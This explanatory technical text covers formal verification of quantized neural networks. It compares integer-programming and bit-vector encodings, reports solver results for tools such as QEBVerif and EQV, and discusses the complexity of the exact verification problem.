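Without bounds, the two hidden neurons need four Boolean variables. Interval analysis shows that r₁ lies between 1 and 4, so h₁ = r₁ and the first neuron needs none. r₂ lies between −2 and 1, so the upper limit of 15 has no effect and the second neuron needs only one.

The bounds also replace the large constant M. For the second neuron, two of the constraints become

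p₂ ≤ r₂ + 2(1 − b) and p₂ ≤ b

This matters because solvers usually begin by letting integer variables take fractional values, which makes the problem much easier to solve. With M = 1,000 and b = ½, p₂ could be almost 500. With the tighter constraints, eliminating b gives p₂ ≤ (r₂ + 2)/3, which is the upper line of the tightened linear analysis. The solver therefore starts from the linear bound of 1.406 on the output and improves it by splitting the problem into cases.

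Two cases settle the property "output below 1.2":

- If r₂ ≤ 0, then h₂ = 0 and the output is h₁/4, which is at most 1.0.
- If r₂ = 1, the rounding constraint requires 3(x₂ − x₁) ≥ 8. The inputs are integers, so x₂ − x₁ is at least 3, which is true only at (6, 9). The output there is 1.0.

So splitting on a neuron's value takes two cases, while splitting the inputs took five steps. For the property "output below 0.9", the solver would find a counterexample such as (12, 3).

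### Encoding the network in bit-vector logic

Henzinger and colleagues encode the network in bit-vector logic, where each variable is a string of bits and the operations match those of a processor. Rounding s/16 to the nearest integer becomes adding 8 to s and dropping the last four bits. The solver eventually translates the formula into Boolean logic.

Bit-vectors can model an accumulator that wraps around on overflow, which Mistry and colleagues consider difficult in a MILP. Their own encoding assumes that overflowing values stay at the limit. The drawback of bit-vectors is that multiplications and long sums produce large Boolean formulas.

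Bounds can also reduce the number of bits used for a weighted sum. A sum between 21 and 57 fits in 7 signed bits, whereas the general formula for two products of 4-bit numbers reserves 10. Henzinger and colleagues also reuse multiplications. If the network needs both 3x and 6x, the encoding computes 3x and shifts it by one bit to get 6x. Both savings helped much less than removing impossible cases of the clamp.

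The next table shows how many robustness questions the solver answered for their 6-bit MNIST network, first with the earlier encoding by Giacobbe and colleagues and then with all the improvements. Both columns use the same underlying Boolean solver.

| Radius | Questions | Earlier encoding | Improved encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 92 | 99 |
| 2 | 99 | 20 | 94 |
| 3 | 96 | 2 | 71 |
| 4 | 97 | 1 | 54 |

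The median time fell from 2,798 to 5 seconds with the improved encoding. This probably understates the gain, because the medians include only answered questions, and those answered with the improved encoding included many harder ones.

### Results with integer programming

Mistry and colleagues found their MILP encoding about ten times faster than bit-vector encodings in most of their tests. The choice of solver also made a large difference. Of 500 properties of a small collision-avoidance network, the commercial solver Gurobi settled all of them, while the free solver GLPK settled 309. Gurobi spent 46 seconds solving, compared with about 1,033 seconds to generate the constraints.

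QEBVerif adapts this encoding to quantization error. Zhang and colleagues place the original and the quantized network in one program and use bounds to remove impossible cases, which Mistry and colleagues did not do. The program must find an input where the difference d between the outputs has an absolute value of at least ε. Absolute values aren't linear, so it introduces η = max(d, 0) and requires

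2η − d ≥ ε

The left side equals |d|. If d = −0.15, for example, η is 0 and the left side is 0.15.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the difference intervals of hidden neurons help the solver. These intervals exclude no real behaviour of the two networks, but they can let the solver rule out cases earlier. The comparison covered 2,700 tasks, each with a one-hour limit.

| Method | Share of tasks settled | Approximate number |
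|---|---|---|
| Symbolic difference analysis alone | 60.19% | 1,625 |
| With the solver | 85.67% | 2,313 |
| With the solver and difference intervals | 88.59% | 2,392 |

The first figure counts only proofs, because the difference analysis can't refute an error bound. The other two also include tasks where the solver found a violation. The complete method settled about 71% of the tasks that the difference analysis had left open. The added intervals accounted for 79 tasks, though they didn't always make the solver faster.

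These percentages apply to the easier part of the benchmark. To save time, Zhang and colleagues left out the two largest radii for ACAS Xu and the largest MNIST network, where the difference analysis proved the smallest share of tasks. The solver would probably have done poorly there too, because it uses the same bounds to simplify the problem.

Huang and colleagues compared EQV with QVIP, an integer-programming tool from 2022, on robustness. QVIP encodes a neuron piece by piece, which introduces many extra variables. The table gives the number of timeouts among 100 images, with a limit of 300 seconds per image.

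| Network | Radius | QVIP | EQV's integer program alone | Full EQV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hidden layer of 100 | 4 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| | 8 | 100 | 7 | 2 |
| | 12 | 98 | 31 | 17 |
| | 16 | 96 | 57 | 15 |
| 2 hidden layers of 100 | 4 | 100 | 7 | 3 |
| | 8 | 100 | 77 | 32 |
| | 12 | 100 | 98 | 73 |
| | 16 | 100 | 98 | 73 |

QVIP doesn't support PyTorch's quantization scheme, so the tools ran on networks with the same architecture but different weights and arithmetic. Huang and colleagues present the comparison only as a reference. The gap is large enough to suggest that EQV's encoding is more efficient, but it doesn't measure the improvement precisely.

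The comparison within EQV is more reliable. The bounds help most at small radii and the gradient search at large ones, where many properties are false. On the network with one hidden layer at radius 16, adding the search to the bounds reduced timeouts from 60 to 15. The hardest cases were near the largest radius at which an image is still robust, where the bounds are too loose to prove the property and counterexamples are rare or absent.

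Running the integer program and the bound computation on 20 threads improved efficiency by less than 10%. Extending the time limit to 30 minutes settled few additional questions for the full tool.

### How hard the exact problem is

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with input size. A problem is in NP if a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and no known algorithm solves them in polynomial time. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. It includes NP, and most researchers believe it also contains harder problems.

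In 2021, Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE. They concluded that it is harder than verifying real-valued networks, which is NP-complete for linear properties. Their theorem depends on two assumptions:

- The property is a formula in bit-vector logic, which can combine the individual bits of different outputs.
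- The problem states the number of bits per neuron as a binary number, so k + 1 digits are enough to specify a width of 2^k bits.

The proof uses both. It translates a logical formula with k "for all" variables into a network whose neurons are 2^k bits wide, one bit for each combination of the variables' values. No practical 8-bit network resembles this construction. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that their logic is more expressive than the linear inequalities that most properties need.

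*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, published in May 2026, treats these assumptions separately. It considers networks whose weights are already in the target arithmetic, and networks with exact rational weights that come with a description of the arithmetic to use.

| What the problem specifies | Linear property | Bit-vector property |
|---|---|---|
| An already quantized network | NP-complete | NP-complete |
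| Rational weights and a fixed-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Rational weights and a floating-point format with a constant exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Rational weights and any floating-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, exact class unknown |

Deciding whether an already quantized network has a counterexample is in NP, because a counterexample has a fixed number of bits per input and can be checked quickly by running the network on it. The problem is also NP-hard, because a network can encode a standard satisfiability problem using only the weights 0, ±½ and ±1, which even coarse number formats represent exactly.

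The 2026 paper argues that the richer property language, rather than quantization, explains the jump to PSPACE. But its own results show that even with this language, the problem remains NP-complete for already quantized networks. The complexity rises only when the number format is also part of the problem and can be exponentially wide. In that setting, the paper's brief proof for linear properties limits the size of a counterexample with a theorem about linear programs, which don't model rounding.

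An ordinary robustness question about a deployed 8-bit network is therefore NP-complete, like its real-valued counterpart. NP-completeness describes the worst case and doesn't predict how long a solver will take on a particular network. When Huang and colleagues tried to verify four networks before and after quantization, a larger share of the questions remained undecided for the quantized versions. With current tools, quantized networks may still be harder to verify in practice.
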